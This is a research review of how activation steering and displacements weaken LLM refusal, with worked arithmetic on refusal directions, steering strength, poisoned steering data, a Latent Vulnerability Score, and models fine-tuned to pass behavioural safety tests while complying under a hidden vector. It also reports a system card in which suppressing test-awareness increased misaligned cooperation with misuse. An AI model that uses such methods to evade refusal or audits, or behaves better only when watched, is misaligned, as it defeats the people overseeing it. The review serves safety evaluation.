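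Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different jailbreaks exploit different features. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes to predict, from the activation at the end of the prompt, whether an attack would succeed. On kinds of attack included in their training, the probes were at least 70 per cent accurate in all five models. On a kind left out of training, they averaged below 70 per cent in most models and often did worse than guessing.

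A shared mechanism could still exist, because a probe can learn features specific to the attacks it was trained on and miss one they all share. Some of Ying and colleagues' truth probes failed in this way. The two studies also differ in that Ball and colleagues tested which changes restore refusal, while Kirch and colleagues tested which features predict that it will fail.

Ball and colleagues' results are in similar tension with those of Zhao and colleagues, who found that many jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The two findings are compatible if the harmfulness signal falls without disappearing. For example, a score that drops from 0.5 to 0.2 is still on the harmful side of zero. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, persuasive wording was the main exception and sometimes pushed the score below zero.

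### Whether few dimensions make refusal fragile

It is tempting to infer that refusal is fragile because only a few directions control it. To test this, suppose a model adds up k perpendicular signals, each of size a, and refuses when the total exceeds half its usual value of ka. The margin is then ka/2. The weights (1, 1, …, 1) have length √k, so the shortest displacement that stops the refusal has length

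(ka/2)/√k = √k · a/2

The full refusal signal has length √k · a, so the displacement is half as long as the signal, whether the signal has 1 dimension or 100. For someone who can aim a displacement freely, the size of the margin matters more than the number of directions.

Spreading refusal across several directions helps against someone who removes only one of them. If refusal depends on four equal signals, removing one leaves three quarters of the total, and the model still refuses. Arditi and colleagues' result thus shows that many models are vulnerable to the removal of one direction, but not that they normally rely on that direction alone. Adding even random vectors can weaken refusal, so such experiments also need random controls.

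A simple control also helps defenders, because one direction is easier to monitor than thousands and a developer can strengthen refusal by steering along it. But Joad and colleagues found that doing so can also make a model refuse harmless requests. And in Ball and colleagues' tests, subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's score on the MMLU exam by 16 percentage points.

By definition, removing one of a set of independent directions does not change how strongly the activations express the others. So if someone removes a direction that a monitor does not read, the monitor can still indicate refusal while the model answers the request. Comparing the monitor's reading with the model's reply would reveal the mismatch.

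That comparison would not help if a prompt lowers the harmfulness signal itself, because the monitor and the reply would then both treat the request as acceptable. Latent Guard detected only 42 per cent of the harmful requests that persuasive wording had got past Llama 2.

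## What happens when a vector is added to the activations

The refusal experiments mostly used directions that researchers had chosen because they control refusal. Several studies have tested whether vectors used for unrelated purposes, such as changing a model's writing style or making its answers more truthful, also affect refusal, and they often do.

### Strength and layer

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a unit vector and α is the strength. The operator usually adds the vector at one layer for every token, and the residual stream carries it to all later layers.

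The same α can be large in one model and small in another, because their activations differ in length. Korznikov and colleagues therefore set α = c · μ, where μ is the average length of the activations at the chosen layer.

Suppose an activation has length 1 and v is a random vector of length 1, added with c = 0.75. In thousands of dimensions the two vectors are almost at right angles, so the sum has a length of about √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25. A transformer layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, which shrinks the original activation to 1/1.25, or 80 per cent, of its usual size. With c = 2 the sum has a length of about √5, and the original shrinks to 45 per cent. Strong steering therefore weakens everything else the model has encoded, even if v is unrelated to it.

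Models can tolerate an added vector up to a certain strength. At a strength of c = 0.75, Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 1 per cent of its accuracy on the MMLU exam, while Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon 3 7B kept their accuracy only up to about c = 0.5. At higher strengths, Falcon produced nonsense.

Random vectors also weakened refusal most in the early and middle layers, with a peak at layer 16 of 32 in Llama, and had much less effect in late layers. α grows with the average length of the activations at each layer, so the weaker effect in late layers cannot be due to the vector being smaller relative to the activations. Korznikov and colleagues infer that steering disturbs the computation that determines whether the model refuses while that computation is still under way.

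### Random vectors and harmless concepts

The main test used the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a standard collection covering ten categories of harm. The models refused all of them without steering. The researchers then tried 1,000 random vectors on every request. Llama answered in 4.6 per cent of cases at c = 0.75, and Qwen in 3.8 per cent at c = 0.5.

The paper summarises the increase as a rise from 0 per cent to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and prompt. These averages hide large differences between requests. Llama answered 13 per cent of the time when the request involved fraud, but 0.1 per cent of the time when it involved sexual content or economic harm. At c = 2, 18 per cent of the vectors made Llama answer one request, which is above the paper's range.

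Vectors for harmless concepts caused about as much compliance as random vectors. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama along each of 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, again at c = 0.75. Average compliance was also 4.6 per cent, although they steered at layer 19 this time. When they compared the two kinds of vector on one request, at the same layer and strength, the features caused 1 to 4 percentage points more compliance than random vectors. One of the most effective features represented verbs that express possibility, a concept no reviewer would flag as dangerous.

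Of the 1,000 features, 817 led Llama to answer at least one harmful request. The paper gives two counts for features that led it to answer five or more: 353 in the text and 668 in a caption. The lower count is more plausible because the average of 4.6 requests per feature implies about 4,600 successes in total. If 668 features had at least five successes each, they would have averaged fewer than seven, although the strongest feature had 35. Random vectors had the same average, and 387 of them led Llama to answer five or more requests.

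A feature that worked on one category of request was usually only slightly more likely than average to work on another, so testing a vector on a few harmful requests cannot show that it is safe on the rest.

### Whether refusal is fragile

Adding a vector three quarters as long as the activation is not a small change, and Llama still refused in more than 95 per cent of cases, so the results don't show that mere noise breaks refusal. Steering also acts on every token of a reply, so it has many more chances to change the outcome in a long answer than in a multiple-choice exam.

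The models may have been close to answering even though the baseline was 0 per cent, because Korznikov and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Under that rule, a model refuses every time even if refusal is only slightly more probable than compliance, and a modest disturbance can make compliance more probable.

It is unclear how the random vectors cause compliance. A random vector might happen to point away from the refusal direction. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector with c = 0.75 typically has a component of 0.75/64, or about 0.012 of the average activation length, along any fixed direction. A component that small would change the response only for requests already very close to the refusal threshold. This explanation predicts that subtracting a vector should strengthen refusal wherever adding it weakens refusal, which would be easy to test.

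Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with a refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. They conclude that simple alignment is not the main mechanism, which seems right for this one direction. (The average is larger than any of the seven individual values they list, so it may be an average of absolute values or depend on the unlisted features.) They did not include the random vectors in this comparison, but the calculation above is enough for those. The features might still overlap with other refusal directions, or later layers might turn the disturbance into a change along the measured direction.

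Rescaling may explain part of the effect. If the refusal signal makes up a fifth of the activation's length, shrinking the original activation to 80 per cent lowers the signal by 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.16. The random vector's own component along the refusal direction, also rescaled, typically changes the signal by less than 0.01. But nearly all random vectors cause the same shrinkage, and different vectors led the model to answer different requests. Shrinkage might bring many requests closer to the threshold for being answered, and the particular vector might determine which ones cross it.

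### Vectors that overlap with refusal

Vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness showed a much clearer link with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) computed each vector as a difference in means between multiple-choice answers with and without the trait. They steered six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and gave them the JailbreakBench requests, both as written and inside two simple jailbreak templates.

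Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points and lowered it by up to 50, measured as the rate with steering minus the rate without it. A fall of 50 points is possible only if the attack succeeded at least half the time without steering, so it almost certainly comes from a test with a jailbreak template.

Steering had less effect on plain requests, typically changing results by less than 15 points. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average change was 3.3 points on plain requests and 20.6 with one of the templates. An illustration in the paper shows this model going from 4 to 42 per cent through steering towards self-awareness alone, which would make that vector a rare exception.

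The name of a trait was a poor guide to the effect of steering towards it. Steering towards sycophancy made models answer more harmful requests, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them answer fewer. The vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effect much better. Li and colleagues measured how quickly attack success changed with the strength of each vector and compared this with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, but close to zero in the smallest. The sample was small, since the p-value for the smallest model implies only about nine vectors.

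To test whether the overlap causes the effect, they removed each vector's component along the refusal direction before steering. In the five larger models, the average change in attack success shrank by about 15 to 25 per cent, so most of the effect remained.

The overlap predicts the effect well, yet removing it changes the effect little. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because a vector that opposes this refusal direction tends to oppose other refusal directions too. The overlap with this one direction would then indicate the total effect while causing only part of it. They add that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

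Their results are compatible with the near-zero similarities that Korznikov and colleagues found. Traits like sycophancy concern how an assistant treats requests, so their vectors are more likely to overlap with refusal than a feature for a type of verb is. A vector can apparently weaken refusal either by opposing it or by disturbing the model in some other way, so a low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

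A vector that lowers attack success isn't necessarily an improvement. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which overlaps positively with the refusal direction, also made Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests.

### Side effects that ordinary checks miss

Developers sometimes want a model to refuse less, because safety training can make it reject harmless questions, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods for reducing these false refusals in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their main comparison, every method also included a safeguard meant to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

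They checked general ability, safety on plain harmful requests, and safety on the same kind of requests with a jailbreak prompt in front. Safety here is one minus a harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard 2. The first row of the table gives the values for Llama 3.1 8B without steering, and the others give the change:

| Method | Answers harmless requests | Safety, plain | Safety, with jailbreak |
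|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

A developer who tested only plain requests would approve most of these vectors. Scores on the MMLU exam and on school mathematics also hardly changed in most cases. The loss appears only with jailbreak prompts. Goyal and Daumé describe it as a drop of 35 to 55 per cent from the starting value of 0.55, or 19 to 30 percentage points. The other three models lost between 5 and 18 points.

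Their explanation is that a jailbreak prompt makes a harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the model. Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 5. A plain harmful request scores 10, the same request with a jailbreak prompt scores 6, and the question about the prop knife scores 5.5. If steering subtracts 1.5 from every score, the knife question falls to 4 and the model answers it, as intended. The plain harmful request falls to 8.5, so the model still refuses it. But the jailbroken request falls to 4.5, so the model answers that too.

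Plots of the activations support this account, with jailbroken requests lying markedly closer to the harmless ones. But the plots show only two dimensions, and a direction in the others could separate the two groups. Partial orthogonalisation is meant to exploit such a difference by making the steering direction perpendicular to the one for justified refusals. Llama's safety still fell by 25 points with this method. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that removing a vector's overlap with refusal left most of its effect.

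### Reworded prompts

Steering can also fail to have its intended effect. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) steered five models towards personas and asked them yes/no questions. They then reworded the questions with three automatic methods, which replace words with near-synonyms or alter individual characters. For each question, the methods searched for a version with a similar meaning that made the steered model as unlikely as possible to give the persona's answer.

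The probability of that answer fell steeply, for example from 0.88 to 0.23 when the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was steered towards following a religion using the difference in means. But without steering, the probability on the original questions was already 0.81, so the software was mostly overturning the model's own answer. The software also stopped searching once the probability dropped below 0.3, which helps explain why so many final values are near 0.25.

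A better measure is the gain from steering on the same text, which Le and Le express in log odds:

gain = log(p_steered / (1 − p_steered)) − log(p_unsteered / (1 − p_unsteered))

On the original questions, steering raised the probability of the persona's answer from 0.81 to 0.88, a gain of about 0.54 in log-odds. If the unsteered probability on the reworded questions were 0.15, the rise to 0.23 would be a gain of about 0.53. Steering would then work about as well as it did on the original questions, even though the persona's answer had become unlikely.

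This measure still shows a real problem, as the share of questions on which steering pushed the answer in the intended direction fell by up to 64 per cent. The other measure is stricter because it counts any reduction in the gain, however slight, as a failure.

The software searched for the most damaging wording, so these figures overstate the effect of an ordinary typo. A reworded question may also have a different answer from the original, even if its similarity score is high.

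The choice of layer was unstable too. Le and Le chose it with an automatic method that scores each layer by how well it separates examples with and without the trait and how consistently the pairs differ. When they reworded the examples, the best layer moved by up to 17 positions. Computing the vectors from reworded examples restored some of the effect for two of the four steering methods, mainly in the medium and large models. However, the automatic method failed to find the layer where the new vectors worked best.

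### Corrupted steering data

A steering vector also depends on the examples used to compute it, which are often generated by a model and not always checked. Oozeer, Namjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, corrupted part of the data for six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. They used 800 pairs of examples per behaviour and three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Steering mostly withstood corruption of up to 10 or 20 per cent of the data, but could change dramatically beyond that.

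The arithmetic of averages explains much of this. Let θ be the correct difference in means. If someone swaps the labels in a share ε of typical pairs, those pairs contribute −θ, and the result is

(1 − ε)θ − εθ = (1 − 2ε)θ

With 20 per cent of the labels swapped, the vector is 40 per cent shorter but still points in the right direction. Random text does even less harm, because it tends to add the same thing to both averages, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

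Corruption is more damaging when the bad examples all represent another behaviour with its own difference φ. The steering vector is then (1 − ε)θ + εφ. If φ is perpendicular to θ and equally long, 20 per cent corruption turns the vector by 14 degrees and 40 per cent turns it by 34 degrees. The vector also contains some of φ, so steering can produce the second behaviour along with the first, as Oozeer and colleagues observed in their experiments.

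*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) reports that steering vectors made from deliberately corrupted data can keep their advertised effect on harmless prompts while making the model less likely to refuse harmful ones.

As a defence, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the ordinary average with a robust one, developed by Lee and Valiant, which gives less weight to examples far from the centre. This repaired most of the damage and made almost no difference when the data were clean, but it failed against one form of coordinated corruption. Most other robust averages they tried did not help. Such a method can only detect examples that look unusual, so it offers little protection if the bad examples lie close to the good ones.

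### Models that correct themselves

Models sometimes recover from steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models everyday questions while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It first discussed standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a mostly correct explanation, with a stray reference to optics.

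The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each topic so that first attempts averaged about 30 points out of 100. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each attempt. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses and improved in about half of those, a success rate of 3.8 per cent. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, stayed below 1 per cent. The measure does not count responses that return to the question without an explicit new start.

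None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering, so steering must cause the behaviour. The behaviour does not depend on the sparse autoencoder features used in the main experiment, since the restart rate was 3.6 per cent with vectors computed from random Wikipedia titles.

The model may correct itself based only on the text it has written. McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the start of an off-topic response to continue. It attempted to correct itself in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of these attempts succeeded. When steered on the same questions, it made an attempt in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases and succeeded half the time. The model therefore doesn't need to detect anything unusual in its activations to correct itself, and steering makes recovery harder.

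They also wanted to know how the model stays on topic after a correction, even though the steering continues. To test whether a few sentences on the right subject are enough, they gave the steered model an equally long on-topic passage and scored what it wrote next. The average score was 30.4, compared with 8.7 without a passage and 54.5 after real corrections. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement.

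The other half may be partly a selection effect. The real corrections came from 447 responses that had improved, which excluded failed attempts, while the continuations after a supplied passage were not filtered this way. A fairer comparison would include every attempted correction.

Some evidence points to specific features inside the model. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that responded differently to matched and mismatched question-answer pairs. Switching them off lowered the success rate from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while switching off similar random features did not. On 20 new questions the rate fell from 5.0 to 3.8 per cent, but that is a drop from about 12 responses to 9, too few to tell whether the result generalises.

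Instructions had a larger effect. When the prompt told Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic, the success rate rose to 14.8 per cent. The model made new starts in 31.7 per cent of responses, and these succeeded about as often as before.

Training had a similar result in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers generated responses that wander off-topic, admit the mistake and then answer properly. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would not learn to wander. With more of these examples in the training data, the model started over more often, but the share of these attempts that succeeded stayed flat. The model was not steered during training, and McKenzie and colleagues suggest that training with steering might work better.

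This kind of resistance probably would not protect refusal. A model that complies with a harmful request is still on topic, so there is no off-topic text to detect. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with a harmless concept, it sometimes opened with a disclaimer and then complied. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content.

Stronger resistance would also have a drawback, because developers use steering to make models more honest or to keep them in their usual role. A model that resists an attacker's vector may also resist the developer's, since it cannot distinguish them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a prompt could suppress self-correction when steering is desirable, but this would also remove whatever protection self-correction offers against an attacker.

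## Measuring how close a model's internal state is to unsafe behaviour

A vector added to a model's activations can leave refusal intact at one strength and stop it at a higher one. One way to assess a model's safety is therefore to measure how far its activations must be shifted before it stops refusing. Ordinary safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests. Each refusal shows which side of the boundary between refusing and complying the activation is on, but not how far it is from that boundary.

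In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation scored 26, the threshold was 24 and the weight vector had length 5, so a displacement of length 0.4 was enough to reach the threshold. Suppose a second model's weight vector has length 50 and its activation for the same request also scores 26. A displacement of 0.04 is now enough, although both models refuse with the same margin and their outputs look identical. (This assumes that the two models' activations are about equally long.)

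### Models built to pass ordinary tests

Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, define the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that tests can certify by observing a model and the vulnerability that appears only when someone intervenes on it. To show that such a gap can exist, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use but to comply when the researchers added a fixed vector at one middle layer. The vector was 6 per cent as long as an average activation. They call the resulting models dissociated models and compare each with its base, the original safety-trained model.

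The researchers first ran static tests, which observe a model without changing it. On 60 plain harmful requests, the dissociated models refused at least as often as their base models. On 15 requests with simple jailbreak wording, the dissociated Llama answered five and its base none, while the dissociated Gemma answered none and its base one. The researchers attribute these differences to chance. If the two Llama models were equally vulnerable, the probability that the same model would answer all five requests on which they disagreed is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. This is the lowest value possible with five disagreements, so the test was too small to show whether the difference was due to chance.

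A later experiment suggests that a more demanding test on text could have exposed the dissociated Llama. Software that searched for token strings to overcome refusal succeeded on 52 per cent of 25 requests with this model, compared with 16 per cent with the base model. The gap in the dissociated model was therefore partly due to testing it with a fixed list of prompts rather than an active search.

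The other static test used a linear probe. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the base model to distinguish refusals from compliant replies, using activations averaged over the reply, and then applied it unchanged to the dissociated model. Its AUC was about 1.0 on both. They conclude that a static probe can't certify robustness. That is true of this probe, but it was trained to recognise refusals, and the dissociated model's refusals are genuine, so there was little difference between the two models for it to detect.

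The last token of the prompt was more revealing. On a scale where 0 is the base model and 1 is a version fine-tuned to be openly harmful, the dissociated models' activations at this token measured 0.98 to 0.99 at the chosen layer, as the researchers had intended. By the final layer, they had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.41. A probe at this token with the right direction would have separated the models easily, but finding that direction required the openly harmful version, which an ordinary auditor would not have. Optimising against a static probe can also make it give a wrong reading.

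### The Latent Vulnerability Score

To measure how easily a displacement makes a model unsafe, Jiang and colleagues define the Latent Vulnerability Score, or LVS. For one prompt and one layer it is

LVS = max(S(y) − S(y′), 0) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

where y is the normal reply, y′ is the reply under the displacement δ, and ‖δ‖ is the displacement's length. S is a harmlessness score from a separate model, and higher values are safer. The small constant avoids division by a number close to zero. If the displacement makes the reply safer, the LVS is 0.

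If a displacement of length 10 lowers the harmlessness score from 2.0 to 0.5, the LVS is 1.5/ln(1 + 10), or about 0.63. If the same drop takes a displacement of length 100, the LVS is 1.5/ln(1 + 100), or about 0.33. Making the displacement ten times as long reduces the LVS only by about half. The logarithm keeps a few very long displacements from dominating the results, but it also means the LVS is not the safety lost per unit of length.

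The researchers take the median score across all prompts. For five invented scores of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 9, the median is 0.3, while the mean is 2.02 because one reply scored 9. To express uncertainty, they use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the scores, allowing repeats, take its median, and do this 500 times. The confidence interval is the range of the middle 95 per cent of these medians. For the five invented scores it would run from 0 to 9, so five prompts would be far too few; the actual measurements used 24.

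An unsafe model can have a low LVS. An openly harmful model scores close to zero because its normal replies are already unsafe. The score also depends on the scale of a model's activations and on the length of the prompt, since ‖δ‖ combines the displacements at all the prompt's tokens. It is therefore best suited to comparing versions of one model on the same prompts.

### Budgets and random controls

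Any such measure must limit the size of the displacement, because a large enough one can make any model produce almost anything. The LVS limits how far each number in an activation may move. In the main comparison, the limit was a thousandth of the largest absolute value in the prompt's activations at that layer. If that value is 200, each number may change by up to 0.2. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers per activation, so the displacement at one token can have a length of up to 0.2 × √2,304 = 9.6.

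Jiang and colleagues also ran an attack with a different limit on the displacement, which could be no longer than the vector from the construction, whose length was 6 per cent of an average activation's. Software searched within this limit for the displacement most likely to make the model comply. The software had no access to the construction vector, so it could not succeed simply by reusing it.

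Each search had a matched control, a random displacement from the same permitted range. Comparing the two shows whether particular directions lead to compliance or the model is sensitive to any disturbance at that layer.

Chosen displacements have larger effects than random ones in nearly any high-dimensional model, so a gap between the two is not alarming in itself. Comparing the dissociated model with its base under the same search is more informative.

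### What the interventions found

In each cell of this table, the first value is for the base and the second for the dissociated model:

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests answered | 0%, 0% | 2%, 0% | 13%, 5% |
| Median LVS | 0.22, 0.56 | 0.23, 0.71 | 0.08, 0.22 |
| Answered under chosen displacement | 3%, 54% | 9%, 86% | 48%, 82% |
| Answered under random displacement | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 12%, 7% |
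| Answered when steered towards harm | 0%, 96% | 8%, 83% | 17%, 88% |

The dissociated models had an LVS 2.5 to 3.1 times that of their bases. Under the chosen displacement, they complied with 54 to 86 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 3 to 48 per cent for the bases. Compliance under random displacements never exceeded 12 per cent. The Qwen base had that maximum, but it also answered 13 per cent of plain requests from a different set with no displacement, so the random vectors probably had no effect on that model.

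The evidence is weakest for Qwen. In a prompt-by-prompt comparison of LVS, the median difference for Qwen was 0.035, with a confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.22, so the scores alone do not establish that the dissociated version is more vulnerable. The intervals for Gemma and Llama excluded zero. The attack results do differ clearly between the two Qwen models, although the attack also overcame nearly half of the base model's refusals.

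All these values come from the layer that the construction targeted, but a real auditor would not know which layer to test. At a strength of 6 per cent, steering worked on the dissociated Gemma only at layer 13, so an audit that checked every fourth layer could have missed the effect. Stronger steering affected a wider range of layers, while the Gemma base kept refusing. An auditor could therefore try several strengths as well as several layers.

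Jiang and colleagues also copied the dissociated model's activations at the targeted layer into the base model while the base model read a harmful request. The base model then complied in 17 per cent of cases for Gemma, 55 per cent for Llama and 43 per cent for Qwen. When they put the base model's own activations back in as a control, the figures were 0, 2 and 13 per cent. So the activations that led to a refusal in the dissociated model often led to compliance when the base model's later layers processed them. The dissociated models seem to correct the effect in their later layers, and a small change to the middle-layer activations is enough to prevent the correction.

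The practical meaning of a small budget is less obvious, because someone who runs a model on their own hardware doesn't have to stay within one. A result at 6 per cent is useful mainly if it predicts other weaknesses that matter. Some evidence suggests it does. The text search succeeded more often on the dissociated Llama, and harmful fine-tuning overcame refusal in fewer steps in all three dissociated models. But the researchers tried the text search on only one model and do not claim that prompts alone are generally enough.

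### Five released models

Jiang and colleagues built their models to have this weakness. They therefore proved that a model can pass static tests and still be close to unsafe behaviour, but not that ordinary training produces such models. To look for the gap elsewhere, they tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests. One of them, Llama 3 8B RR, has had extra training intended to make its representations more robust, and Dolphin is a version of Llama 3 whose developers removed its safety training. Here the researchers steered along each model's own difference in means between harmless and harmful requests:

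| Model | Chosen displacement | Random displacement | Steering, 6% | Random steering, 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B RR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8B | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Of the four models with safety training, only Qwen showed a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. It answered 16 of the 60 requests when steered with the chosen vector and 8 with the random vector. The outcomes differed on eight requests, and in all eight Qwen complied only with the chosen vector. If the vector's direction made no difference, the probability of such a one-sided split would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. At twice the strength, the split was 11 to 0. The effect is still modest compared with that in the dissociated models, and Qwen answered 15 per cent of the requests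 without any intervention.

These results are mildly reassuring, but the survey could have missed a lot. It tested one middle layer per model, and the dissociated Gemma responded to light steering at only one layer. With only 60 requests, a model that answered none could still answer about 5 per cent of such requests in general. The steering control was a single random vector, and random vectors can differ in their effect on refusal. A model that withstands a displacement of 6 per cent may still fail at 25 per cent, the lower end of the range in which Korznikov and colleagues saw random vectors weaken refusal.

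### Whether a displacement works in another model

These audits require access to a model's activations. A text jailbreak designed for one model often works on others, but Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that displacements of activations usually don't transfer, because two models can behave alike while arranging their activations differently. Someone without access to a closed model's activations therefore probably can't rely on a displacement computed in an open model.

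The earlier model, with weights (3, 4) and activation (6, 2), scores 18 + 8 = 26. A second model stores the same information as (2, −6) and reads it with weights (4, −3), which also gives 8 + 18 = 26. If the second model always rearranges the first model's activations in this way, the two give the same score for every possible text, so any jailbreak that works on one works on the other. But the displacement (−0.3, −0.4), which lowered the first model's score to 23.5 and made it unsafe, changes the second model's score by 4 × (−0.3) + (−3) × (−0.4) = 0.

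The general argument has the same form. If the first model computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its activation for the text x, a second model can use the activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw. The matrices cancel, so the output is the same. A displacement δ changes the first model's score by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most harmful displacement for the first model, the ratio of the two effects is

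R = (w · Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For the second model, the carefully chosen displacement is just a random one, so it typically has only a small fraction of the effect, and half the time it even makes the model safer. Gupta and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance of strong transfer in H dimensions:

P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2)

With 4,096 dimensions, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over is less than three in a billion. Real models differ by more than a random rotation, so this figure applies only to the simplified theory.

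The researchers tested the idea on ten image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Displacements in one classifier's layers rarely fooled the others, although a few from the first layer did. For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of freely adjustable vectors placed before the embeddings of the user's text. They optimised soft prompts to overcome refusal in one model and inserted them into others whose vectors had the same length. Across eight models, these attacks almost never transferred, but their strength varied greatly from one attempt to the next, which limits the conclusions. Soft prompts also enter at the input, so this experiment did not test displacements in the middle layers of language models.

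Soft prompts did transfer between closely related models. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved several versions during training. Soft prompts made for one of the 13 resulting models often worked equally well on the others. The cosine similarity between these models' activations for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models trained independently by different developers.

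Some of the independent models were nevertheless very similar by another measure, which compares the pattern of similarities between texts and ignores rotations. This fits the theory, in which the models share a structure but not its orientation. Gupta and colleagues suggest that transfer may become easier if larger models converge on the same representations. Convergence by a measure that ignores rotations would not be enough by itself, because a vector taken from one model would still point in the wrong direction in another. An attacker could correct for the rotation by comparing the two models' activations, but an attacker with access to the closed model's activations would not need a transferred attack.

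Attackers without the weights are therefore mostly limited to text attacks, which do transfer between models. A closed model fine-tuned from a public one may be an exception, because attackers could use the public model as a stand-in. Outsiders can also upload images to models that accept them. These models convert images into vectors, so an image can act much like a displacement. But earlier studies failed to transfer image jailbreaks between such models, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to each model converting images in its own way.

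Auditors also cannot use one set of harmful vectors to test every model, so they have to search for these vectors separately in each independently trained model.

### Interventions in a laboratory's safety audits

Developers have the access that such audits require. Models often detect that they are being tested, and they might behave better for that reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the company checked for this by suppressing the model's representation of being tested and repeating its safety evaluations. This is a narrower test than measuring how much displacement the model withstands.

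The researchers computed four vectors, each from contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt said the assistant was being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other said only that it was having a conversation. They subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the average activation length in the middle layer, which was roughly the most they could use before the model's output became strange. As controls, they used vectors from pairs of sentences on unrelated topics, such as a train arriving or leaving. These are stricter controls than random vectors because they lie along directions that the model uses to represent something.

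Subtracting the testing-versus-conversation vector made Claude Opus 4.6 say less often that it was being tested. It also moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, in which another model probes it over many conversations. Cooperation with misuse by users and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys the model increased most, while self-preservation and unprompted deception increased less. The other three vectors and the controls had much smaller effects. With this vector suppressed, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than the unmodified Claude Opus 4.5 but better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

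Misaligned behaviour stayed near zero in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, as did flattery and willingness to help deceive a user. Scores on biology questions also stayed the same, so they gave no sign that the model had been hiding its abilities.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in misuse. Its tests may make the model look safer than it is in real use, or the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case that suspicion would help in real use too. The vector might also overlap with refusal directions, as Li and colleagues found for several trait vectors. Repeating the audit with that overlap removed would show how much the overlap contributes, though Li and colleagues' experience suggests that some of the effect would remain.

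The suppression was incomplete, which makes the blackmail result less reassuring. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words, to look for awareness of testing that Opus 4.6 did not mention. The measured rate of such awareness fell after the intervention but was still fairly high. It may be an overestimate, because one positive description among 50 sampled tokens was enough to count a whole conversation. If the oracle wrongly reported awareness for 2 per cent of tokens, it would flag 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of conversations in which there was none.

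The effect of suppression seems to differ between models. According to the website allthings.how, the same kind of intervention increased deceptive behaviour more in a later model, apparently Claude Opus 4.7, than in earlier ones, and Anthropic released the model without fully resolving the finding. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's activations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has only modest effects on behaviour.

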